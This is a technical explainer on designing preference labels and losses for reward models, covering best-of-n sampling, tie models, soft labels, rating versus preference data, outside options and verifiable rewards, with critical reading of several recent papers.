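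The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues show how readily a model trained with this loss learns to recognize the source. Their model heard about a second of speech and had to distinguish the true continuation from other snippets. It was given no speaker labels, yet a linear classifier could tell from its internal representation which of 251 people was talking, with 97.4% accuracy. The choice of rival snippets also affected what else the model learned. A linear classifier identified speech sounds correctly 57.3% of the time when the rivals all came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. With mixed speakers, the model could presumably find the true continuation by matching the voice, so it had less need to learn the sounds. A reward model could similarly pick out the preferred answer by the style of the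 language model that wrote it.

The simplest protection is to draw winners and losers from the same source. A developer who wants both human and model answers can mix them in each candidate set and let annotators choose without knowing who wrote each answer. Good model answers then win some of the time, and the source alone no longer predicts the label. If annotators still prefer the human style, the reward model will learn that preference, as it should. Using separate sources for winners and losers is less risky when the sources differ in the quality the developer cares about. Hong and colleagues, for example, generated the losers from instructions with some of the requirements removed.

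### Four answers and a judge who never errs

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) applies the density ratio to best-of-n choices. A judge who makes no mistakes picks the winner from n draws from the base distribution. The loser is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so it is independent of the winner. The developer discards the pair if both are the same answer.

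Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. All n draws are no better than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all are strictly worse with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The best draw is therefore y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, assuming that no two different answers are equally good. Dividing by the base probability P(y) gives the learned reward:

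r(x, y) = log( (F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ) / P(y) ) + c(x)

Suppose there are four possible answers, each with a probability of 1/4, and the better of two draws is chosen. The worst answer is chosen only if both draws produce it, which happens 1/16 of the time. The others, from second worst to best, are chosen 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 of the time. Dividing each share by 1/4 and taking logs gives the first column of rewards below. The last column shows the rewards if the loser is the worst of a separate set of four.

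| Answer | Best of two, random loser | Best of four, random loser | Best of four, worst of another four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −1.39 | −4.16 | −5.16 |
| Third | −0.29 | −1.45 | −1.47 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.47 |
| Best | 0.56 | 1.01 | 5.16 |

The order is right in every column, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds for any base distribution. But the gaps depend only on the answers' ranks, their base probabilities and n. The table would be the same whether the four answers had true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 or 0, 97, 98 and 99. Under the random utility model, annotators' errors indicate how close two answers are in quality, but this judge makes no errors.

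When each individual answer is rare, as in most real text, and the losers are drawn at random, the learned reward is close to (n − 1) log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the share of draws that y beats. With n = 4, an answer that beats 99% of draws scores about 2.05 higher than a median answer, but one that beats 99.9% scores only 0.03 higher than that. A reward model trained on random losers therefore penalizes poor answers but barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. If the losers are instead the worst of n, the reward is close to (n − 1) log( F(y) / (1 − F(y)) ), and going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by 6.9.

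Going from two draws to four in the table widens the gap between the best and second-best answers from 0.34 to 0.99. If reinforcement learning starts with both answers equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the best answer 29 times as likely as the second-best in the first case and about 20,000 times as likely in the second. Raising n without changing β in effect weakens the penalty. Normalising the scores to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes most of the difference, since the two gaps become 0.46 and 0.51.

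### When the winner and loser come from one set

In practice, the loser usually comes from the same n candidates as the winner, either picked at random from the others or chosen as the worst of the set. With a perfect judge, the winner is then always the better answer, so every record of a given pair has the same winner. If the model can give any score to any answer, no finite scores minimize the pairwise loss, just as with a single label on a single pair. The softmax loss over the whole set has the same problem.

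Fresh draws keep the gaps finite because they sometimes produce a loser that is better than the winner, which has the same effect as an annotator error. In the four-answer example, this happens in 29% of the usable pairs at n = 2 and 13% at n = 4.

As n grows, reversed pairs become rarer and a random loser from the set becomes almost a fresh draw, so the two kinds of data become more alike. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned rewards also become more alike if the possible reward functions form a convex class with bounded values. For random losers, the average squared difference in reward gaps is at most a constant divided by n − 1. When the loser is the worst of the set, the other kind of data uses the worst of a separate set, and the bound shrinks exponentially with n. But this is because both kinds of data then almost always pair the single best answer with the single worst.

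The constants make these results less useful than they look. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, the proof's constant for random losers is over a million, so the bound is too loose to be informative at n = 4 or n = 16. The gaps that the fresh-draw reward requires also grow in proportion to n, so they eventually exceed any fixed limit.

Human annotators make mistakes, which keeps the gaps finite even when both answers come from one set. If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, pairing the best answer with a random loser gives the right odds, as split pairs do. Pairing it with the worst answer exaggerates the odds, even more than using "worst" marks alone. In the earlier example with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the strong answer is best and a given weak answer is worst 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 5% of the time. The learned odds would be 6 to 1, although the true odds are 3 to 1.

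### Wider margins and fewer kinds of comparison

A developer with limited data must also consider how quickly the model learns to order answers correctly. The margin is the difference between two answers' target rewards. If it is wide, the model can estimate both rewards poorly and still order the answers correctly. With fresh-draw losers, the margin grows by about log( F(y) / F(z) ) each time n increases by one.

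But a larger n also means that most comparisons involve the top answer. In the four-answer example, the two worst answers make up 8.3% of pairs at n = 2, 2.1% at n = 4, and about five in a million at n = 16. Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two different reward functions, one can compute the average squared difference between their reward gaps, first on the training pairs and then on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first average to the second. If it is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

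They describe connectivity as exponentially small in n, but for random losers their upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with n. In the four-answer example, if every pair is equally likely in the test and each answer has a free score, connectivity is 0.72 at n = 2 and 0.56 at n = 4, and it never falls below 0.5. The lower-ranked answers are still paired with the best one, so the model can compare them through it. Connectivity falls much further when the loser is the worst of a separate set, to only about 0.015 at n = 16, and the second- and third-best answers then hardly appear.

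Their bound on accuracy includes an error term that is inversely proportional to the product of n² and the connectivity, and that shrinks as the amount of data grows. A larger n can therefore help a great deal when there are few labels, but with many labels this term is already small and missing comparisons become the main concern.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a different reason to be wary of lopsided comparisons, arguing that nearly tied pairs are the most informative. It recommends asking about pairs whose estimated gap could still have either sign. A pair with a wide estimated gap needs no label, even if the estimate is very uncertain, as long as every plausible value is above zero. The paper also notes that a reward model can identify the best of three answers and still put the other two in the wrong order. When n is large, most comparisons are between an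 excellent answer and an ordinary one, and the reward model may already rank these correctly.

### Tests of the trade-off

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on synthetic data with 16 items, each of which served as both a prompt and a possible answer. The true reward came from a small neural network, and the losing answers were fresh draws. With few training pairs, larger candidate sets gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 matched or beat every larger n, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. But this setup has only 1,920 possible combinations of a prompt and two answers, so the largest dataset covers each about 68 times on average, far more than any dataset of real text could.

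Pukdee and colleagues' second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions, and answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge was an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the new reward model was a linear layer on a frozen copy of the Llama model. When losers were drawn at random from the same set, 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at n = 2. Using the worst answer as the loser helped when data were scarce and made little difference otherwise. As the data grew, smaller sets came to match larger ones in accuracy but never did better. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible answers.

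The fourfold saving in labels exceeds the Fisher information estimate, by which a best-of-n choice is worth at most two separate pairs. That estimate assumes annotators who make errors on nearly equal answers, while the judge here was perfectly consistent. The larger sets also required 32,768 answers, twice as many as the pairs did. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, so 2,048 sets need 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. Pukdee and colleagues claim that a tournament needs at most log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Larger sets therefore save annotators time only if picking the best of 16 is much faster than making 15 separate comparisons. This may be true of images, which people can take in at a glance, but is unlikely for long answers.

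### Changing the base distribution

A larger n widens every margin, but a developer can widen particular margins by changing which answers the model samples. The margin between two answers depends on how many draws fall between them in quality. With n = 4 and rare individual answers, an answer that beats 50% of draws scores about 4.8 above one that beats 10%. If the model samples more mediocre answers, so that the better answer beats 80% of draws while the other still beats 10%, the gap grows to 6.2. When the losing answers are drawn at random, the gap depends on the ratio of the two percentages, so extra answers near the bottom have more effect than the same number near the top.

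Pukdee and colleagues tested this on questions about safety, school mathematics and general instructions. They grouped answers by Skywork score and changed how often they drew from one band, 30 percentile points wide, raising its share of the draws from 30% to about 68% or lowering it to about 8%. They then trained on only 512 pairs, with n = 4 and random losers, and repeated each run ten times.

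On the safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, adding answers from the lowest-scoring band improved accuracy most. Adding high-scoring answers lowered accuracy substantially, and removing low-scoring ones also lowered it. This fits the prediction, because the test required telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, and the added low-scoring answers probably lay between the two.

The mathematics results fit Pukdee and colleagues' advice less well. They had recommended a base distribution with many nearly correct solutions, but on GSM8K questions, accuracy rose when they removed answers from the middle band and fell when they added high-scoring ones. Each test pair consisted of a correct solution and the wrong one that Skywork scored highest. They explain that the original answers were already strong, with scores around 25, while the wrong answers in the test averaged about 15. This is plausible,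 but they proposed it after seeing the result. They had also dropped every test pair in which the correct solution did not lead by at least 2 points on Skywork's scale, so the test excludes cases where Skywork scored the wrong solution higher.

On general instructions, adding more answers from several middle and high bands lowered accuracy, and including fewer answers from those bands raised it. In all three experiments, a base distribution concentrated on high-scoring answers made poor training data, even though each chosen answer was better. For finer adjustments, a developer would do better to try several distributions on a small scale than to rely on the theory.

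### Choosing n and the sampling model

When human annotators judge text, sets of two to four answers are a sensible default. Four is worth considering when the prompt is long, and two when prompts are short or samples tend to contain near-duplicates. Nothing in these experiments supports asking people to read 16 answers. A small n is also better when an automatic judge uses little compute and generating answers uses most of it, because the same number of answers then gives more sets. A large n makes most sense when labels are few and picking a winner is quick, as it may be with images.

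The developer should record all the losers, whatever the size of the set. Keeping only the winner and one random loser from a set of four preserves one of the three comparisons that the annotator made, while the softmax loss uses all three without extra labels.

The sampling model should produce the mistakes that the reward model will later have to recognise. For a safety filter, the candidates should include flawed answers as well as polished ones. A reward model that will pick the best of many good answers needs comparisons among good answers, and losers drawn at random from a mixed pool rarely provide them. If one model can't produce the necessary range, the developer can use several, as long as they all contribute answers to the same candidate sets and each model's answers can both win and lose.

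### When the policy moves away from the data

Even a well-chosen base distribution goes out of date, because the policy changes during training. Suppose the new policy's typical answer is better than 99% of the old policy's answers. Of 10,000 sets of four answers from the old policy, only about six would contain two or more in that top 1%. The reward model has therefore been trained on almost no comparisons between answers this good, so its scores for the new answers depend on how it extrapolates. Training the policy on those scores will also favour answers that the reward model overrates, which leads to reward over-optimisation.

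Ziegler and colleagues compared summarisation policies trained on people's choices among fresh answers generated during training (online collection) with policies trained on choices among the starting model's answers only (offline collection). Each policy used 60,000 labels. Three people judged summaries of 1,024 texts from each of two datasets, and the majority preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table.) The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate.

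With 5,000 labels on the style tasks, the online policy won only 50% of comparisons on positive sentiment and 52% on vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data because a language model already represents sentiment well. The policy may also have stayed closer to the starting model's range of answers.

The summarisation result is less certain than 1,024 texts would suggest, because training varies from run to run. On the same Reddit data, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against the one trained with 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so a difference of this size can arise by chance, and the advantage of online collection was only slightly larger. On news, online collection scored 3 points higher on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that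 this gap may be mostly noise. On Reddit, the difference was about 0.1 points. Still, annotators favoured the online policy on both datasets, and there is a clear reason to expect it to do better.

Collecting labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, also leaves time to remove an unreliable worker's labels before they reach the reward model. Each new batch should include some sets that mix old and new answers. If every set contains answers from only one version of the policy, no label directly compares new answers with old ones, and the model has to infer which are better from features that both share. The OpenAI researchers regularly asked annotators in their online runs to choose among two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy. They did this to measure progress, but they could also add the choices to the training data, which linked the scores of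 the two models' answers.

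## Labels that say more than which answer won

If the annotator marks B, "It's Canberra.", the exact-match target treats "Canberra." and "Sydney." the same, although the annotator knew that the first was right and the second wrong. The annotator couldn't record that difference because the form accepts only one winner. A developer can change the form, but then the loss has to change too.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at how much is left out when a label records only a single winner. Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on contested local topics, with three people per prompt. They marked each answer separately as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, and recording only a single winner would have discarded all but one of them.

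That percentage is weak evidence that participants agreed on particular answers. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if each judgement had been made independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. But people clearly accept several answers when the form allows it. Picking one winner also created differences that weren't in the judgements. The answers in positions A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, yet they won on 57, 36 and 14. Breaking ties in favour of the earlier position would produce this pattern.

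### Vote shares as targets

If several people judge the same candidate set, the developer can replace the ones and zeros with the share q_i of annotators who picked each answer:

L = −Σ_i q_i log p_i

The gradient on each score is then p_i − q_i. For pairs, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats the share of M raters who prefer an answer as an estimate of the true preference probability. This estimate is rough when M is small. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and with ten raters the standard error on an evenly split pair is 16 percentage points.

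Vote shares avoid treating one person's pick as the final answer, but the raters of each prompt have to represent the people whose preferences matter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as treating each label as a random draw from the whole population. Training on single labels needs the same assumption, but chance differences in who judged which prompt can average out over many prompts. A developer who treats one prompt's vote share as the truth about that prompt can't rely on this averaging.

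Recording each vote as a separate example already gives this gradient on average, so any gain comes from collecting more labels. The gain may also be small. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label, but the reward gaps were still about the same for pairs the annotators disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on. Vote shares also don't solve the problem of near-duplicate answers, because the votes still split between them.

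*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes soft labels from the votes in four datasets by taking each answer's share, with a tie counting as half a vote for each answer. In one dataset, annotators could call an answer slightly or clearly better, but both count as one full vote. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels reduced how much the model learned from wrong and ambiguous preferences but didn't help it tell similar answers apart. That is unsurprising, since a label near 50% means the two answers are close.

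### Ties between two answers

Many developers discard ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers to legal questions by a fixed list of criteria and dropped every tied pair, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Chen, Yang and colleagues note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that the developers of Llama 3 also left out pairs with similar answers.

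Two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model can use these pairs. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences. The judge perceives the true gap d = r_i − r_j plus a random error, and declares a tie if the result lies between −α and α. Then

P(i wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Davidson (1970) instead wanted to keep the odds between the two possible winners at exp(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

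P(i wins) = exp(r_i) / Z

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r_i + r_j)/2) / Z

where Z = exp(r_i) + exp(r_j) + 2ν exp((r_i + r_j)/2). Some papers leave out the 2, including *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), so their ν is twice as large for the same data.

Both models need labels from a form that lets annotators mark a tie. They allow for annotators being unable to tell two answers apart, but assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the reward gap, with the same α or ν for everyone. Chen and colleagues set these constants so that two equally good answers tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 and ν = 1. A developer can also learn the constant together with the reward, as *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) does.

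In the running example, the half-trained model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. If an annotator has to choose one and picks B, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes A's score down with a gradient of 0.62. If the annotator calls them tied, the gradient falls to 0.19 under Rao-Kupper and 0.06 under Davidson, and it is zero once the scores are equal. Counting the tie as half a vote for each side gives 0.12. This half-vote rule is the limit of Davidson's model as ν approaches zero.

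The choice of model also determines whether discarding ties biases the reward. Under Davidson's model, the remaining wins follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so discarding ties loses data but doesn't bias the reward. Under Rao-Kupper with α = ln 3, a true gap of 0.5 would look like a gap of 0.75 in the remaining data, because ties replace a larger share of the weaker answer's wins.

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO, training policies for translation and summarisation. When they added near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer marked as the winner, the policies got worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. With either tie model, adding the same pairs did not make the policies worse and kept them closer to the starting model. However, annotators had not labelled these pairs as ties. For translation, the researchers sampled 32 outputs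 per sentence and took the two with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they used the pairs that an earlier DPO model separated least. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties and calls for datasets in which people label them.

A tie model can also supply the reward directly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) runs a tournament, with ties allowed, among a group of answers from the policy, and uses their Rao-Kupper strengths, minus a length penalty, as the training rewards. A prior keeps the strength finite for answers that win or lose every match.

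### Sets of acceptable answers

With four candidates, the annotator could mark every acceptable answer instead of the best one. If S is the set of marked answers, the simplest loss adds up their softmax probabilities:

L = −log Σ_{i in S} p_i

The gradient is p_i for an answer outside S, as before, and p_i − p_i / P_S for an answer inside S, where P_S is the sum of the probabilities in S. The second gradient is never positive, so the loss never pushes a marked answer's score down.

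The table shows the gradients in the running example for four labels, one per column. In the first, the annotator marks only B. In the second, the annotator calls A and B joint winners, and the developer gives each a target of one half. In the third, the annotator marks A and B as an acceptable set. In the last, ten annotators split 4, 4, 2 and 0.

| Answer | Score | B marked best | A and B tied, half each | A and B summed as a set | Vote shares 40, 40, 20, 0% |
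|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.474 | −0.026 | −0.148 | 0.074 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.713 | −0.213 | −0.090 | −0.113 |
| C | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | −0.026 |
| D | −1 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

A label that names a single winner pushes A down far more than any other answer. Using vote shares instead cuts that push by more than four-fifths. The rest is justified, because the model gives A a 47% chance of winning and only 40% of annotators picked it. Labeling A and B as tied pushes A slightly up. D, the wrong answer, has the same gradient in every column, so giving A a richer label doesn't protect D.

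The set loss has a weakness that the half-and-half target lacks. It raises A more than B, since the upward push is proportional to p_i, and so widens the gap between two answers that the annotator accepted equally. The loss can approach zero even if B ends up with a terrible score, as long as A wins. Adding up probabilities is right when the annotator would have picked one of these answers and nobody recorded which. If the annotator means that A and B are *both* better than C and D, the loss should use the probability that they fill the first two places in either order:

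P = p_A × p_B / (1 − p_A) + p_B × p_A / (1 − p_B)

This comes to 0.45 in the example. The gradients are then −0.243 for A, −0.398 for B, 0.469 for C and 0.173 for D, so B rises faster than A and the gap between them closes.

Marking a set removes the assumption that only one answer deserves credit, and it takes only a few extra clicks because the annotator has already read all the answers. But the loss treats every unmarked answer as worse than the marked ones, which is false if the annotator stopped after finding two good answers. A form that requires a yes or no for each answer, like the one Chua and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

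### Strength of preference

Annotators can also record how much better the winner is. The most common practice, according to Lambert, is to throw this information away and keep only the direction. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, instead used it as a margin m in the loss for pairs:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

If the winner had a rating of 5 and the loser 2, for example, m could be 3. Suppose the reward model currently scores the winner 1 point above the loser. The gradient raising the winner's score is 0.27 under the ordinary loss and 0.88 with a margin of 3, because the lead is still 2 points short of the margin. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

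The margin loss has the same form as the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, with the margin in place of α, but it has no term for ties, so the scores are no longer log-odds. If 80% of annotators prefer an answer and every label has a margin of 1, the learned gap is about 2.15, compared with 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin loss assumes a fixed conversion between steps on the annotator's scale and points of reward, instead of assuming that all wins are alike.

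A developer can avoid setting that exchange rate by multiplying the loss by m instead:

L = −m log σ(r_w − r_l)

A strong preference then counts as several weak ones. If four people find A slightly better (m = 1) and one finds B much better (m = 3), the learned odds are 4 to 3 in favour of A, instead of the 4 to 1 that unweighted choices would give. The weights therefore reflect some of how much people care, which is missing from plain choices. But three levels are too few for the earlier Pell Grant example, where 80% of users lost 1 point and 20% gained 10. Even at the top weight of 3, the minority would count for 0.6 against the majority's 0.8.

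### Ratings, and a comparison on the same answers

Ratings drop the comparison altogether. The annotator gives each answer a score s, and training minimises

L = (r(x, y) − s)²

If A and B both get 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, they have the same target even if the annotator would have picked one over the other. Ratings also fix the level of the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that pairwise training leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt. Training on ratings requires a stronger assumption about annotators, namely that the step from 1 to 2 means as much to them as the step from 3 to 4, and that a 3 means the same thing from every annotator.

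A fair comparison of ratings and preferences requires both kinds of label on the same answers, each collected for its own purpose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, provides such data. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

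The preferences mostly agreed with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time, so the preferences contained information that the ratings did not.

The researchers then trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Each score is the average accuracy over four categories. The last column shows models whose training started from the helpfulness regression model instead of Llama.

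| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on all five ratings scored 92.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. Their combined method trains first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences, with the loss multiplied by the strength of each preference. ExPO then moves the weights further in the direction they moved during the second stage. This brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

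They explain the advantage of multiplying over the margin using pairs the model already gets right. If an annotator called an answer much better and the model puts it ahead by only 1 point, the margin loss is 2.13 and the multiplied loss is 0.94. If the model instead puts the wrong answer ahead by 3 points, the margin loss is 6.0 and the multiplied loss is 9.1, so multiplying puts more weight on real mistakes.

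Most of the differences in the table are too small to support a firm ranking. The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model from the same starting point are 0.3 points apart, or roughly nine test prompts. When the researchers removed 42 training prompts that shared wording with the benchmark, their combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, so less than 1% of the data can cause a change of this size. They also reported the best RewardBench score among several checkpoints of each model. Both types of model drew on the same prompts and answers, but the regression models made two passes over the ratings, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass over 6,766 filtered pairs, so the amount of training data differed.

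The evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other is somewhat better. When the second stage used preferences derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no improvement on regression alone. Reversing the order of the stages gave 92.2. DPO policies also did better when trained on the real preferences than on the derived ones, scoring 40.4% against 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of answers that adjusts for length. Those scores had standard errors of about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

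Wang and colleagues left a tie option off the form to keep annotators from avoiding a choice. Near-ties still occurred, and the researchers dropped the 22% of pairs whose combined preference came out at zero. They also told annotators to prefer the shorter of two answers that were otherwise equal. An annotator who followed this instruction would have to mark "Canberra." above "It's Canberra.", and the reward model would learn that the shorter answer is better.

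### An option to reject every answer

Suppose all four candidates had named the wrong city. An annotator who must choose will mark one of them, and a set of acceptable answers would be empty, which makes the summed probability zero and the loss infinite. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a further choice to the form, an outside option that means no answer is acceptable. They treat its value as a threshold C(x) that depends on the prompt and define the reward as the answer's value above this threshold, R(x, y) = r(x, y) − C(x). The outside option then has a reward of 0 and contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator:

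P(answer i) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j)))

P(none) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j)))

The 1 fixes the zero point, because adding 100 to every score would now make "none" almost impossible and change the loss. A positive reward means that an annotator who saw only this answer would be more likely to accept it than reject it. The model learns R directly, without estimating C(x). Thresholds can differ between prompts, so a score of 0 doesn't stand for the same quality everywhere. For example, annotators may hold an answer to a factual question to a stricter standard than a poem.

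If the scores in the running example were rewards of this kind, the model would assign a 15% probability to a rejection. After a rejection, all four scores would go down. If B were picked, the downward push on A's score would still be 0.40, compared with 0.47 without the outside option. This label corrects the level of the rewards but only slightly reduces the downward push on a good runner-up.

The model no longer assumes that some answer is always worth choosing, but it still assumes IIA, now for the outside option as well. Rho and Lee accept this as a tolerable approximation. If annotators see four near-duplicates of a borderline answer, and accept all four half the time and reject all four otherwise, the model has to fit 1 / (1 + 4 exp(R)) = 1/2, which gives each copy a reward of −1.39. The same answer shown alone would get 0. Asking for a yes or no on each answer separately applies the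 same model to one candidate at a time, which avoids this problem but gives up the direct comparison between answers.

The developer must also keep rejections in the proportion in which they occurred. Discarding half of them to balance the dataset raises every reward by ln 2, or 0.69, so some unacceptable answers are scored as acceptable. Wang and colleagues excluded all labels of "neither response is valid", which cleans the data for comparisons but removes any information about the absolute level of the rewards.

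### Stopping when an answer is good enough

A known zero point lets best-of-n sampling stop early. Rho and Lee generate up to 32 answers in batches, stopping after any batch if the best answer so far scores above a threshold. If none of the 32 answers does, the system can return the best one or decline to answer.

For speed, they set the threshold to 0. For reliability, they raise it with the number of answers, because among many bad answers one is likely to get a high score by mistake. To find the right increase, they first identify hard prompts, for which the reward model accepts clearly fewer than 5% of 150 sampled answers. F(t) is the share of scores on these prompts that are at or below t. The threshold τ for N answers satisfies

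F(τ)^N = F(0)

so the best of N answers passes as often as a single answer would pass at 0. If 98% of scores on hard prompts are at or below 0, the threshold for 16 answers is the 99.87th percentile. In their experiment, it was 0.26 for 4 answers, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The reward model decides which prompts are hard, however, so this procedure can't correct a kind of bad answer that the model consistently overrates.

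They tested both settings on film reviews, with two batches of 16. A false acceptance is an answer that passes even though its true score is below zero.

| Method | False acceptances | Share of passing answers that are acceptable | Share of acceptable answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, threshold 0 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, raised threshold | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |

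Stopping at the first acceptable answer cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more false acceptances. Raising the threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also increased the share of acceptable answers rejected from about 5% to about a third. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the batches from the effect of the stricter threshold, which a developer could also apply to an ordinary best of 32. The counts for each method add up to 2,000, although the test used 1,000 prompts, so the percentages are safer to rely on.

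Rho and Lee simulated the choices instead of collecting them from people. A sentiment classifier scored each review between −1 and 1, and they added Gumbel errors to these scores and to the outside option's 0. The errors are large compared with the scores, so the simulated annotator, shown two reviews with the worst possible score, would reject both only 58% of the time. The reward model, built on a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, learned a useful threshold from 10,000 of these noisy choices. This is encouraging, but the simulated annotator followed the assumed choice model exactly, and people may not.

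### What the extra labels cost

Differences between annotators affect ratings the most. If one annotator is a point stricter than the rest and happens to rate most of the tax answers, regression will learn that tax answers are worse. In a comparison, the strictness cancels because the same annotator judges both answers. Assigning prompts at random, averaging several annotators' ratings, and subtracting each annotator's own average all reduce the error. The outside option has a milder form of the problem. Annotators differ in what they accept, but this can shift only one boundary rather than a whole scale.

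Annotators can hide carelessness behind a tie button, which is why Nvidia forced them to choose. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer A to D, and 30% of all annotators click "tie" without reading. If the developer counts ties as half votes, A's share falls from 80% to 71% and the learned gap from 1.39 to 0.90. A's share would also be 71% if the form had no tie button and the careless annotators clicked at random. Forcing a choice therefore helps only if it makes people read more closely, which Wang and colleagues did not test. With a tie button, the developer can at least see who uses it suspiciously often, or drop the ties and recover the full gap of 1.39.

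The extra work varies greatly. Marking a tie, a set of acceptable answers, a preference strength or an outside option takes a click or two once the annotator has read the answers. For the Nvidia data, several people each gave ten ratings, a preference and a written justification for every pair. Collecting vote shares multiplies the whole labelling cost by the number of raters. With money for 30,000 choices, a developer can label 30,000 candidate sets once or 6,000 sets five times. If annotators follow the softmax rule, both options give similar total information about the rewards, but single labels cover five times as many prompts. Repeated votes are therefore better used on a small sample, to find out how much people disagree and about what.

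## Rewards defined by correctness, criteria or a reference answer

To score answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" without an annotator, a developer can store "Canberra" as the reference answer and have a program give each candidate 1 point if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, so "Sydney." gets 0. This reward depends on whether an answer meets a standard, not on the other candidates. Adding ten paraphrases of "Canberra." would change no other answer's reward, several answers can get full marks, and a 1 means "correct" on every prompt. Developers use such rewards widely in mathematics and programming, where the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they don't need to train a reward model to compute them.

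Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. A program that compares text letter by letter gives "Canberra." a 1 and "It's Canberra." a 0, and it rejects "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". The exact-match target makes the same error when an annotator picks the first of two equally good answers.

Proofs are even harder to check against a reference answer. To show that √2 is irrational, one student assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms and derives that a and b are both even. Another rewrites the equation as a² = 2b² and counts how many times 2 divides each side. Both proofs are valid, but they share almost no lines. Comparing only the last lines doesn't help, because a flawed proof can also end with "so √2 is irrational".

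### Checking whether two answers are equivalent

For short answers, the usual remedy is a rule-based checker. It extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form and applies hand-written rules, so "0.5" and "1/2" become the same number. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, generated two answers per question, and had GPT-4o label every answer right or wrong against the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 1,000 of these answers.

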